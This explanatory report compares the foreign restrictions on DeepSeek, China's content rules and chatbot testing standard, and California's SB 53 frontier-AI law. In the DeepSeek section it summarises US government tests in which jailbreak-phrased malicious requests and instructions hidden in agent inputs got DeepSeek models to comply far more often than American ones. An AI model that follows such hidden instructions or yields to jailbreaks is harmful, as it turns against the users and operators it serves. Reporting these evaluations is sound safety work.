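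### What tests found in DeepSeek's answers

US officials and academic researchers have found that DeepSeek's models avoid or distort some subjects sensitive to the Chinese government. In 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models. The test used 190 open-ended questions on Chinese history and politics, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

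TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek's V3.1 followed such narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. Most foreign users would therefore have seen less of the problem than the fourfold figure suggests.

CAISI is not a neutral judge. The US commerce secretary used its results to call reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". But *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports similar findings. It measured how far several models' answers to 100 questions on China-sensitive topics departed from those of a comparison group. R1's answers departed significantly on these questions but not on 100 sensitive questions about the United States. A version of R1 hosted by Amazon's cloud service did not differ significantly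 on either set, so the behavior depends partly on who runs the model. The comparison models were mostly Western, and R1 might not have stood out against a Chinese comparison group.

DeepSeek's own service also has a filter in front of the model. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested R1 with prompts, nearly all in Chinese, on 646 politically sensitive topics. For some, DeepSeek's interface returned the error "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer.

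DeepSeek has also shown bias on topics other than China. StopFake describes an audit of six models using seven questions about the war in Ukraine. In that audit, DeepSeek was largely accurate in English and Ukrainian but endorsed Kremlin talking points in several Russian answers. Seven questions are too few to estimate how often it does this.

The safety tests showed a much larger gap. CAISI made overtly malicious requests using a common jailbreaking technique, a way of phrasing a request to get around a model's refusals. R1-0528, the most resistant DeepSeek model, answered 94% of the requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also hid malicious instructions in material that AI agents had to process, and agents based on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely to follow them as agents based on the American models.

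No foreign authority appears to have required DeepSeek to change its political answers or strengthen its refusals. The US House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) complained that the model censors information as Chinese law requires, but its report was not binding on the company. Italy's competition authority, AGCM, did not raise false claims about Chinese history in its case on hallucinations, though the case might have covered them because they are also inaccurate.

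Foreign authorities probably had no suitable law for ordering DeepSeek to change its answers, so they took the simpler course of restricting access. Privacy regulators can demand a lawful basis for moving data, but few democratic governments can order a chatbot to discuss the Tiananmen massacre. DeepSeek would also have had trouble obeying without a separate version for foreigners, because Chinese rules discourage such discussion.

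### What adoption explains

| | Italian privacy order | South Korean suspension | US federal order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption at first action | Millions of downloads worldwide | About 1.2 million users in the country | No current user count |
| Time since the app's launch | 15 days | 1 month | 18 months |
| Trigger | A sudden rise in use, and an inadequate reply | Privacy concerns after the launch | A federal security review |
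| Instrument | Urgent order under privacy law | Suspension that DeepSeek accepted | Order under procurement law |
| Behavior demanded | None | None | None |
| Result | App withdrawn, website still usable | Return after 72 days | Removal from civilian agencies |

The privacy policy that the Garante criticized was more than seven weeks old when the regulator acted, having last been updated on December 5, 2024 (the order misprints the year as 2025). The chatbot had been available to Italians for over a year, so the Garante could have raised its objections earlier. The Garante's announcement of the block, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), mentions that millions of people had downloaded the software within days. Revenue does not appear to have been a factor, since the chatbot was free and DeepSeek ran no advertising campaigns in Italy.

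The response to V3 shows that censorship alone had not been enough to provoke regulators. DeepSeek released V3 a month before the rise, and it drew no comparable official response, although it already censored some answers. *R1dacted* (2025) tested V3 on 10,030 prompts that R1 had censored, and V3 censored 1,344 of them, or 13%. Because the prompts were chosen for R1's refusals and V3 may refuse others, this result can't establish how much more R1 censors overall.

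R1's release, the app's rise and the fall in technology shares all came within a week, so the timing does not show whether regulators were responding to DeepSeek's popularity or to its fame. The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, cited downloads and data, not R1's abilities or Nvidia's losses. However, a legal order would be unlikely to mention the stock market even if that was how an official first heard of DeepSeek.

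Chinese ownership, strong capabilities and censorship were probably not enough to bring on a wave of blocks like the one DeepSeek faced without wide use. Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, and CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* found it about as censored in Chinese as DeepSeek's R1-0528, with both following about 26% of the Party's talking points on an expanded test. But after a month, developers had downloaded it only a tenth as often as R1 at the same age, and it does not appear to have drawn a similar wave of blocks. The comparison is imperfect because developer downloads do not measure how many people use a chatbot app, and R1 had the advantage of novelty.

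DeepSeek was already Chinese-owned before January 2025, so its ownership helps explain the form the pressure took but not why it began then. The storage of user data in China was central to the European complaints, and governments would have had much less reason to ban an equally popular French chatbot from their devices. The Garante also acted faster than it had against ChatGPT, which it blocked four months after its release.

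Restrictions diverged after the first weeks. South Korea relaxed its restrictions in April 2025, while the Garante does not appear to have lifted its order, which has no end date. The United States tightened its rules in 2026. The size of DeepSeek's audience abroad over this period is hard to track, but CAISI found that downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025. The US order is consistent with that growth in one respect, because it covers software built on the models as well as DeepSeek's own app.

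Nagle (2026), in *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems*, points out that Mullin issued the order in July but the department made it public only in October. DeepSeek's October model therefore cannot have triggered the order, although news of the order came a couple of days after that model's release, as Chen (2026) noted in *Homeland Security bans DeepSeek use in federal civilian agencies*. An earlier model, V4 Pro, might have contributed, since CAISI had rated it the most capable Chinese model it had tested. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) covered capability and cost but not censorship or refusals.

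## China: controls at launch, and more when users multiply

When DeepSeek opened its chatbot in November 2023, foreign authorities paid no attention, but Chinese rules on what it could write already applied. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, had published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT's launch. Chinese chatbots had almost no users at that point. Baidu, China's main search company, had opened its chatbot, Ernie Bot, to a limited group of testers only the month before.

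### The Interim Measures of 2023

The CAC and six other agencies issued the final rules on July 10, 2023, effective August 15. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023, AGORA's English text) cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Providers can be companies or individuals, including developers that supply their models only through a programming interface.

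Article 2 exempts companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A bank can therefore give a chatbot to 300,000 employees and remain exempt, but a start-up is covered as soon as it offers one to the public.

Article 4 contains the main rules on model behavior. It requires providers to uphold the "Core Socialist Values", the Communist Party's official list of national, social and personal virtues. It prohibits content that incites subversion or separatism, endangers national security, harms the nation's image, or promotes terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence or obscenity, as well as "fake and harmful information". Providers must also prevent discrimination, respect other people's rights and make answers more accurate.

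If a provider finds illegal content, Article 14 requires it to stop generating it, correct the problem by measures such as further training, and report to the authorities. Few of the Western demands on chatbots mention retraining.

Article 17 also requires providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment, report it to the cyberspace authorities, and file their algorithms. The Measures do not define the phrase or give a number of users. But the article refers to other state provisions, including a 2018 rule on online services that calls for a new assessment when strong user growth significantly changes a service's influence on public opinion. Growth could therefore already lead to a second review, though nobody had specified how much growth was needed.

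### What the final text softened

The Library of Congress' *China* (2023) compares the final text with the April draft:

| Subject | Draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Security assessment | Every public service, before launch | Only services able to influence opinion or mobilize people |
| Users' identity | Providers must ask for real identities | No such requirement |
| Training data | Providers answer for the legitimacy of their sources | Providers take "effective measures" to improve quality |
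| Penalty | A fine of up to 100,000 yuan, then about $14,000 | No fine of its own |

Some of these concessions are smaller than they look. An earlier regulation on synthetic media still requires providers to verify users' identities, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). Article 7 still requires training data to come from lawful sources. A $14,000 fine would have been small for Baidu, and the authorities kept the power to suspend a service in serious cases.

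The Library of Congress lists no comparable softening of the rules on political content. The government made it easier to launch a chatbot, presumably because it wanted a domestic industry, without giving developers more freedom over what the chatbot could write.

### How providers test the answers

A national standard, in force since November 2025, turns these general demands into numbers. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation by a Georgetown University research center, lists 31 risks in five groups:

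| Group | Number of risks | Examples | Minimum test questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of socialist core values | 8 | Subversion, separatism, harm to the national image | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, region, gender | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Breach of copyright, disclosure of trade secrets | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to health, reputation or privacy | 20 |
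| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Badly wrong or useless medical or financial answers | 20 |

The test of a text chatbot works as follows:

1. The provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks and updates it at least monthly.
2. It draws at least 1,000 questions at random, and people judge the model's answers. At least 90% must contain none of the risks. The provider also tests at least 1,000 questions with software, using the same pass mark.
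3. From a separate bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, it draws at least 300. The model must refuse at least 95%.
4. From another bank of at least 500 questions that the model should answer, it again draws at least 300. The model may refuse no more than 5%.

Suppose a provider's bank has 2,000 questions and its model would answer 240 of them badly, or 12%. A random sample of 1,000 would include 120 of these on average, with a standard deviation of about 7. The model passes only if the sample includes 100 or fewer, which would happen in less than 1% of draws. If the model would answer 210 badly, or 10.5%, it would pass in about a quarter of draws. The sample is large enough to identify a clearly inadequate model, but a model just over the limit could pass by chance.

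The pass mark applies to all the risks together, so a model could pass while failing every question on one of them. If 50 of the 2,000 questions concern separatism, about 25 will appear in the sample, and failing them all would lower the model's score by only 2.5 percentage points. The model might also pass the refusal test. If the bank of 500 has the minimum of 20 questions on separatism, about 12 would appear among the 300 drawn, and a model can answer up to 15 questions it should refuse and still pass. Officials would be very unlikely to accept such a model, so the published pass rates probably understate what they expect on the most sensitive subjects.

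Under the limit on refusals, a provider cannot pass by making its chatbot refuse everything about China, because the questions a general model should answer must include some on China's political system, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs. The chatbot has to answer most of these without harming the national image, which gives the provider a reason to train it on the official account.

The tests do not become stricter as a service grows. The standard sets the same 10% limit on bad answers for a chatbot with a hundred users as for ByteDance's Doubao. Doubao had more than 382 million monthly users in the first half of 2026, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's AI Sector Attracts Over 95 Billion Yuan in Financing* (2026). The standard's only requirement that explicitly depends on size is that the number of monitoring staff be appropriate to the scale of the service.

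Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft the standard. As Stigler's theory would predict, established companies helped write a rule that costs small ones the most per user. Every provider needs the question banks and a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, no matter how few people use its product. But CSET's editors doubt that the authorities can enforce the stricter requirements when competition is so fierce and new models appear so often.

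### More than a thousand filed services

Providers had completed filings for 748 generative AI services by the end of 2025, including 446 that year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). By October 31, 2026, the total had grown by two-thirds to 1,245, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

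Another 955 apps or features use a model that someone else has already filed. Their developers register with a local office instead of completing the national procedure. Local registration spares a small company much of the work, which gives it a reason to build on a larger company's model rather than train its own. Both kinds of service must display the name of the filed model and its filing or registration number.

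Most filed services must be small, because a few apps have most of the audience. ABC Color's *China ya registra 1.245 servicios de inteligencia artificial generativa* (2026) puts the number of people who use generative AI in China at more than 700 million. Stand-alone AI apps had 440 million monthly users in March 2026, according to estimates by the analytics firm QuestMobile in DoNews' *豆包*. Doubao had 340 million, Alibaba's Qwen 170 million and DeepSeek 130 million, with many people using more than one. Filing therefore can't be mainly a response to popularity, or the register would contain only a few dozen names.

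### Political answers in popular and less popular models

Reporters Without Borders (RSF), a press freedom group, compared chatbots from three Chinese companies, including Baidu and DeepSeek. RSF's *Controlling information in the age of AI* found that the chatbots' answers differed only slightly and closely resembled the official Chinese narrative. RSF attributed the similarity to how little room the authorities allow.

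In the tests described earlier, Chinese models less popular than DeepSeek's R1 also censored or slanted some answers, as one would expect if every provider has to meet the same content rules from the start.

Testing the model alone can miss some of the censorship, because a provider may also filter answers in the interface, as DeepSeek does. A filter is easier to adjust than the model if officials complain after launch.

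These studies cannot show whether officials demand more political control from a service once it becomes popular. Testing that would require asking the same model the same questions, with its filters in place, before and after a rise in users. Even then, the developer might have changed the filters for its own reasons, such as fear of embarrassment.

### Human-like services and the second assessment

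China's clearest user threshold applies to services that simulate a person's character and offer continuing emotional interaction. The CAC and four other agencies issued measures for these services on April 10, 2026, which took effect on July 15. The measures exclude customer service, question answering, work assistants and education if they involve no such interaction. A general chatbot can therefore be covered because of one feature, such as a virtual girlfriend.

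City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese law firm's translation of the final text, sets out when a provider must assess its service and report to the provincial cyberspace office. Under Article 22 it must do so:

- when it launches the service or adds a human-like feature
- when new technology significantly changes the service
- when it has at least 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users
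- when the service may pose risks to national security or the public interest
- when the authorities require it

These thresholds are so low that they separate hobby projects from businesses rather than single out the largest companies. The DSA's strictest tier begins at 45 million monthly users, 450 times China's monthly threshold, although the EU has less than a third of China's population. Character.AI would have passed the Chinese monthly threshold with 0.5% of its users.

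A provider that reaches a threshold must complete another assessment, but faces no new limits on what its chatbot may write. It must examine how it handles training data, complaints and users in crisis, and report how many users it has, how long they stay and how old they are. The provincial office reviews the reports every year and can inspect the company in person. A repeat assessment can still change a model's behavior, because it may reveal problems that did not appear among the first few thousand users.

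The demands on behavior apply from launch:

- Article 8 bans content that encourages, glorifies or hints at suicide or self-harm. It also bans manipulating users into unreasonable decisions.
- Article 13 requires a chatbot to comfort users who show extreme emotions and encourage them to seek help. If a user's life is clearly in danger, the provider must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact.
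- Article 14 bans virtual partners and virtual relatives for everyone under 18. Children under 14 need a guardian's consent for other human-like services.
- Article 18 requires a reminder about the time spent after every two hours of continuous use.
- Article 19 forbids the chatbot to keep talking in order to stop a user from leaving.

The final text applies the two-hour reminder to all users, although Latham & Watkins lists it among the duties toward users who show signs of dependence. California requires break reminders only for users the operator knows are minors.

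Article 8 also bans a form of sycophancy. A provider may not cater to users excessively in ways that induce emotional dependence or addiction and damage their real relationships. The ban would cover a companion that agrees with a user's every complaint about their friends until the user stops seeing them. It probably would not cover a work assistant that praises a bad business plan. The US attorneys general defined sycophancy more broadly in their December 2025 letter.

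Article 10 regulates a service's goals as well as its answers. Providers may not design a service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence. The law professor Chen Liang, quoted in Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026), expects the rules to move companies away from maximizing engagement. An inspector would have trouble proving a forbidden goal without internal documents, since a company can say that long conversations show users are satisfied.

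As in 2023, the regulators relaxed some demands after consulting the public. The December 2025 draft, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知*, required the two-hour message to tell users to pause, while the final version only requires it to draw attention to the time. The final version also drops the draft's ban on providers simulating an older user's relatives. Providers now need separate consent to train models only when they use sensitive personal information, rather than any conversation data. The user thresholds did not change.

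Fines under the measures reach their maximum of 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) only if a violation has harmed someone's life or health. They do not increase with users or revenue, though other laws may allow heavier penalties. For a large company, suspension of new registrations or the whole service is a much greater threat.

Some Chinese legal scholars consider the measures too imprecise. 董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, argue that the measures need better definitions and should set different duties for direct and indirect providers. They also object that the measures in effect identify vulnerable people only by age, and propose considering mental state too. A lonely 30-year-old may be at greater risk from a virtual partner than a 17-year-old with many friends, but the ban protects only the 17-year-old. However, companies can check age far more easily than mental state, and asking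 every user about mental illness would create a privacy problem.

### Companions disappear from the largest apps

The companies behind the two most popular chatbots responded before the measures took effect. Alibaba decided to take Qwen's AI agent features offline until it worked out how to comply, and ByteDance then announced the same for Doubao, according to Trivium China's *ByteDance joins Ali in pulling AI agents offline* (2026). ByteDance and other companies also removed AI companions that some users depended on. Siu, Osawa and Yang describe a 15-year-old in Shanghai who had relied on a Doubao companion for emotional support in *Crackdown on AI Lovers Ignites Heartbreak in China*.

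The measures ban virtual partners only for minors, so removing companions for adults as well went further than the text required. ByteDance may have given up little by doing so, because Doubao has many other uses. Without the companions, ByteDance also has a better argument that Doubao is a question-answering service outside the measures. A company that sells only companionship cannot do the same. Some such services evidently remain, since the CAC's list for September and October 2026 includes one new human-like service.

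Users looked for ways to pressure the companies to restore the companions. Their reaction resembled the distress of Replika's users in 2023, but it did not prevent the removal. Platform power is probably weaker where users cannot vote out the officials who made the rule.

### Enforcement against large and small services

In April 2026 the CAC acted against three ByteDance products for failing to label AI-generated content properly: the video editor CapCut, the image and video generator Dreamina, and Catbox, an app for talking to AI characters. The regulator summoned their operators, according to Jiang's *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps* (2026). TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI generated content* (2026) reports that the CAC cited the 2023 Interim Measures among other laws. ByteDance is the country's largest chatbot company by users,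 but the case did not concern its chatbot, Doubao.

In the first phase of a national campaign against the misuse of AI, officials took action against more than 14,000 AI products, including websites, apps and agents, Xinhua reported. That phase ended by early July 2026. One aim was to find models whose providers had not filed them. The total is more than six times the number of services and apps on the official lists, so most of the products must have been small or unregistered, although a single platform can host many agents.

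羊城派's *网信办督促豆包、元宝、千问等大模型整改，AI乱象整治已清理违规信息561万余条* (2026) reports that in the second phase, officials named four leading chatbots (Doubao, Qwen, Tencent's Yuanbao and Baidu's Ernie) and urged the companies behind them to inspect their models and get better at blocking content harmful to minors. The companies improved their filters and risk question banks. Authorities removed more than 2,400 illegal websites, platforms and apps during the campaign.

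Large services thus received more individual attention, while thousands of lesser-known products faced removal or other direct action. The official figures cannot be used to compare how strictly authorities treated the same offense in large and small services. They also conflict, since the September report gives 5.61 million deleted items for the whole campaign and the July report gives more than 6 million for the first phase alone. The choice of the four chatbots is still informative, because a regulator concerned with total harm would start with a service like Doubao, where a better filter protects more children than it would in an obscure app.

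Companies may also choose to restrict their popular chatbots on matters of public concern. Before the national university entrance exam in 2026, the companies behind Doubao and Yuanbao announced that they would disable answers to exam questions while it took place, according to DoNews. They gave fairness as the reason, and it is unclear whether officials had asked them to. DoNews also reported that Baidu and the speech-technology company iFlytek had not announced clear limits.

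### DeepSeek's treatment at home

DeepSeek's sudden rise, which led to blocks abroad, brought it recognition in China. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended a meeting with Premier Li Qiang on January 20, 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1. Four weeks later, Liang joined other business leaders at a symposium with Xi Jinping. The meeting with Li came a week before the app topped Apple's US chart, so at least some officials had noticed the company before it became famous worldwide.

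Regulators also protected DeepSeek's name. Copies of its website and app multiplied in early 2025, and authorities fined a Hangzhou company that charged people for a fake "DeepSeek local deployment", according to Digital Watch's *Fake DeepSeek and ChatGPT services draw penalties in China*. The same set of cases covered imitations of ChatGPT, so the enforcement was as much ordinary trademark and consumer protection as support for a national favorite.

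DeepSeek helped draft the testing standard, which gave it some influence over the rules, as it did many competitors. The authorities published the standard three months after DeepSeek's rise, but an earlier draft dates from May 2024, so the company may have started contributing before it was famous. In July 2026 the CAC praised DeepSeek for detecting manipulated training data, and the September report did not list it among the four chatbots that officials had pressed to carry out self-inspections. DeepSeek had 130 million monthly users in March, too many for officials to have overlooked it, so its omission suggests that official attention does not depend only on the number of users.

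None of this proves direct state funding or lighter content rules. An official who celebrates a company has reasons to protect it but also to watch it closely, because a politically embarrassing answer from a national champion's model would reach more people and reflect on the government.

### What a larger audience changes

| | 2023 Interim Measures | 2026 measures on human-like services |
|---|---|---|
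| Adoption at first action | Almost no users of Chinese chatbots | 340 million monthly Doubao users, only some of whom used companions |
| Time since launch | 1 month after Ernie Bot's limited release | More than 2 years after Doubao's launch |
| Trigger | Launch to the public | Launch, then 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly users |
| Instrument | Regulation, with filing and possible suspension | Regulation, with repeat assessments, small fines and possible suspension |
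| Behavior demanded | Socialist values, and no banned content | No induced dependence, and no virtual partners for minors |
| Result | 1,245 filed services by October 2026 | Companions removed from popular apps |

In China, most content demands apply before a service has any users, so a developer cannot release a politically unrestricted chatbot and wait until it is popular to adjust the answers. As a service grows, it faces more assessments, needs more monitoring staff and gets more attention from officials.

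China's controls at launch count against the idea that governments demand more of a model's behavior only after commercial success. Chinese regulators worry about what a service could do to public opinion, so they have a reason to act before it launches. They also apply the same pass rates to everyone, although the lighter registration for apps built on filed models gives small developers some relief.

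Adoption probably influenced the decision to write the 2026 measures. Latham & Watkins describes the rapid growth of Chinese companion apps as background to the measures, and chatbots were already a mass product when the CAC published its draft. The popularity of companion apps as a category can therefore lead to new limits on model behavior, which then apply to new apps from launch.

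## California's frontier law: revenue as the trigger

Under California's law on the most advanced AI models, a developer's duties depend on how much computation it used to train a model and, for the heavier duties, on its revenue in the previous year. They do not depend on the number of users, whereas China requires another security assessment when a human-like service reaches a certain number of users. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

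### Who owes what

Under SB 53, a company is a "frontier developer" once it begins to train a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations. This threshold is ten times the one in the EU's AI Act. The company is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together also had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Revenue from any line of business counts, not only AI sales.

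The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed the duties when it reviewed the bill that September:

| Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers, in addition |
|---|---|
| Publish a report with each new frontier model, covering its intended uses and any general restrictions on use | Include summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part |
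| Report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and review it every year |
| Make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Make no materially false statements about compliance with the framework |
| Do not retaliate against safety staff who report serious dangers | Give those staff an anonymous internal channel |
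| | Send the state regular summaries of risks from models in internal use |

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The harm done by a chatbot that flatters a delusional user or mishandles a suicidal teenager falls outside this definition, however many people use the chatbot.

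SB 53 requires developers to explain whether and how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. It sets no standard for what a model must refuse, even for those risks. But a large developer must follow the framework it publishes, which makes its voluntary promises enforceable. If a company writes that it will not release a model with certain biological abilities without particular safeguards, breaking that promise violates state law. The company may weaken the promise first, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

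The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. At an annualized revenue of $50 billion, OpenAI takes in that much in about ten minutes.

### How the revenue line rose

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had earlier written a stricter bill, SB 1047. It applied to models that passed the same compute threshold and cost more than $100 million to train, and it would have required outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and convened an expert group. The group's *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended what it called "trust but verify", in which companies disclose how they manage risks and others check those disclosures.

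The revenue test entered SB 53 late and changed quickly:

1. On July 9, 2025, Senator Scott Wiener's office, in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, announced that the bill, until then about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster, would require transparency from the largest AI companies. At this stage "largest" meant only those above the compute threshold.
2. A week later the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) proposed a revenue test of $100 million "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". It also added yearly outside audits from 2030, following the expert group's advice on third-party assessment.
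3. Amendments of September 5 raised the line to $500 million, dropped the audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also removed the attorney general's power to redefine which developers the law covers.

The committee said the later changes addressed "opposition concerns". The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, while the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations opposed it unless amended. Anthropic supported the bill. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, also attributes the weakening to industry lobbying. The committee did not say which groups prompted which changes, so it is unclear who proposed the $500 million figure.

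Some of the changes made the law stricter. The July version would have imposed nothing on developers with less than $100 million in revenue, whereas the final law applies the lighter duties to every frontier developer. Legislators also lowered the casualty threshold for a catastrophe from 100 to 50.

The committee's reason for the revenue test fits the idea that governments demand more of companies that can pay more. Stigler's theory that companies use regulation to keep competitors out fits less well, because a higher revenue threshold relieves medium-sized developers and does nothing for Google or Meta. The largest companies did, however, gain from the removal of the audits and the lower penalty.

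### Anthropic on both sides of the line

Anthropic's growth shows what the choice between $100 million and $500 million would have meant. According to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from about $100 million to $1 billion during 2024. It was about $9 billion at the end of 2025. The law counts what a company took in over the whole year, which one can estimate by assuming steady percentage growth:

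revenue for the year = (rate at end − rate at start) ÷ ln(rate at end ÷ rate at start)

- 2024: (1,000 − 100) ÷ ln 10 = $391 million
- 2025: (9,000 − 1,000) ÷ ln 9 = $3,641 million

If SB 53 had applied in 2025, Anthropic would have owed only the lighter duties that year, assuming it had begun training a model above the compute threshold. With the $100 million revenue threshold, it would have owed the heavier ones. When the law took effect in January 2026, Anthropic's revenue was far above both revenue thresholds.

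The example also shows a delay between revenue growth and the heavier duties. On the same assumption, Anthropic's annualized revenue passed $500 million in September 2024, but its revenue for a full calendar year first exceeded that amount in 2025. The duties would therefore have started in January 2026, more than 15 months after sales reached that pace, and a developer can release several generations of models in that time.

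### What should set off the duties

The July 2025 version of SB 53 included criteria for the attorney general to use in defining a large developer. A company should be able to tell before training whether the law covers it, the test should be simple, and outsiders should be able to verify the result. Training compute does well on the first two criteria because developers plan training runs in advance, but outsiders usually have to estimate the amount. Measured capability is more closely related to the danger, but developers can't measure it before they train the model.

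The expert group compared thresholds based on a developer's size, the cost of training, a model's measured properties, and the model's effects, such as how many people use it. It considered computation the most attractive measure of cost for now, preferably combined with other measures. It was skeptical of general tests of a developer's size, so the legislature partly departed from its advice by adding a revenue test.

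Computation also goes out of date as a measure. Developers learn to get the same ability from less of it, and they can train a small model on a large one's answers, a technique called distillation. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, supported regular updates to the thresholds for such reasons. If, for illustration, the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, a model trained with 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations in 2027 could match one that took 10²⁶ in 2025, but the law would not cover the newer model.

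At the same time, spending on computation keeps growing, which brings more models over the threshold. JD Supra cites a projection of about 30 models above 10²⁶ operations by 2027 and more than 200 by the beginning of 2030, so the number would roughly double every year. Many of them would no longer be at the frontier. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), critics of SB 1047 had warned that a fixed threshold might both capture routine development and miss smaller models with dangerous abilities.

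The revenue test limits the first problem, because a small company whose ordinary model crosses the compute threshold has only the lighter duties. The state's Department of Technology must also review the definitions every year, starting with a report due by January 1, 2027. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes this review as a response to the risk that the law's scope will gradually expand. The department can only recommend changes, though, so an outdated threshold remains in force until the legislature changes it.

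Neither test deals with a small firm that builds a dangerous model cheaply. DeepSeek shows that the possibility is real. The committee listed its R1 among examples of modern frontier models, yet R1 was far below the threshold. DeepSeek built it on V3, for which it published the figures needed for a standard estimate of training computation, six operations per active parameter per word fragment:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10²⁴

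That is about a thirtieth of 10²⁶. R1's further training would have added to it, but probably not nearly enough to reach 10²⁶. SB 53 would not have covered R1 even if DeepSeek had been a Californian company with billions in revenue.

A second kind of small firm has plenty of money but no customers. Safe Superintelligence, for example, raised billions of dollars before it sold anything. If such a company trained a model above the compute threshold, it would have the lighter duties and would not need a risk framework. Revenue is a reasonable guide to what a company can afford if it relies on sales, but it understates what a company funded by investors can afford.

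*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating companies instead of models and selecting them by how much they spend on AI research and development, for example $1 billion a year. A company's security, internal use of models and handling of incidents create risks that can't be traced to any one model. A spending threshold would also cover a rich laboratory with no sales, which a revenue threshold would miss, but it would still miss a dangerous model that was cheap to develop. The argument for accepting this gap is that the largest spenders will usually reach a new danger first, which gives governments some time before smaller firms catch up.

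European law uses the number of users as a criterion in both the DSA and the AI Act. This works for harms that grow with a chatbot's audience, but a single user with bad intentions could cause a catastrophe, and a model could cause one with no users at all, during its developer's own tests.

### Other states and Congress

As passed by the legislature in June 2025, New York's RAISE Act covered developers that spent more than $100 million on computation for training. Governor Kathy Hochul, who signed the act that December, negotiated amendments that replaced this threshold with California's $500 million revenue threshold. The law takes effect in January 2027 and requires incident reports within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

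Illinois followed in mid-2026 with SB 315. The law requires large developers to undergo the independent audits that California had dropped and strengthens whistleblower protections, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the three states' definitions as nearly identical. OpenAI has endorsed this convergence as a route to a national standard and calls it "reverse federalism". Complying with one set of definitions across three states is cheaper for a developer than complying with three, even if each state adds its own requirements.

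Congress rejected a ban on state AI regulation in 2025, but that December President Trump issued Executive Order 14365, which directs the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. KPMG (2026) warns that some state laws on frontier models may face such challenges. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so the administration needs a court or Congress to agree. The administration has also turned to the Federal Communications Commission, which opened an inquiry into overriding state AI laws. California opposed that inquiry, according to the California Attorney General's Office in *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*.

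Several proposals for a national law competed in Congress in 2026, including a House draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Senate draft, and the FRONTIER Act. None appears to have become law by early December. Bills that have not passed when the new Congress takes office on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and their sponsors would have to start again.

SB 53 already lets developers report incidents under a federal standard instead of the state's if California's Office of Emergency Services designates that standard as at least substantially equivalent, according to the text on CounselStack. The provision covers only incident reports. A federal law that overrode the state laws entirely would also remove the duty to publish and follow a risk framework, unless Congress included a similar duty.

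### The first year of enforcement

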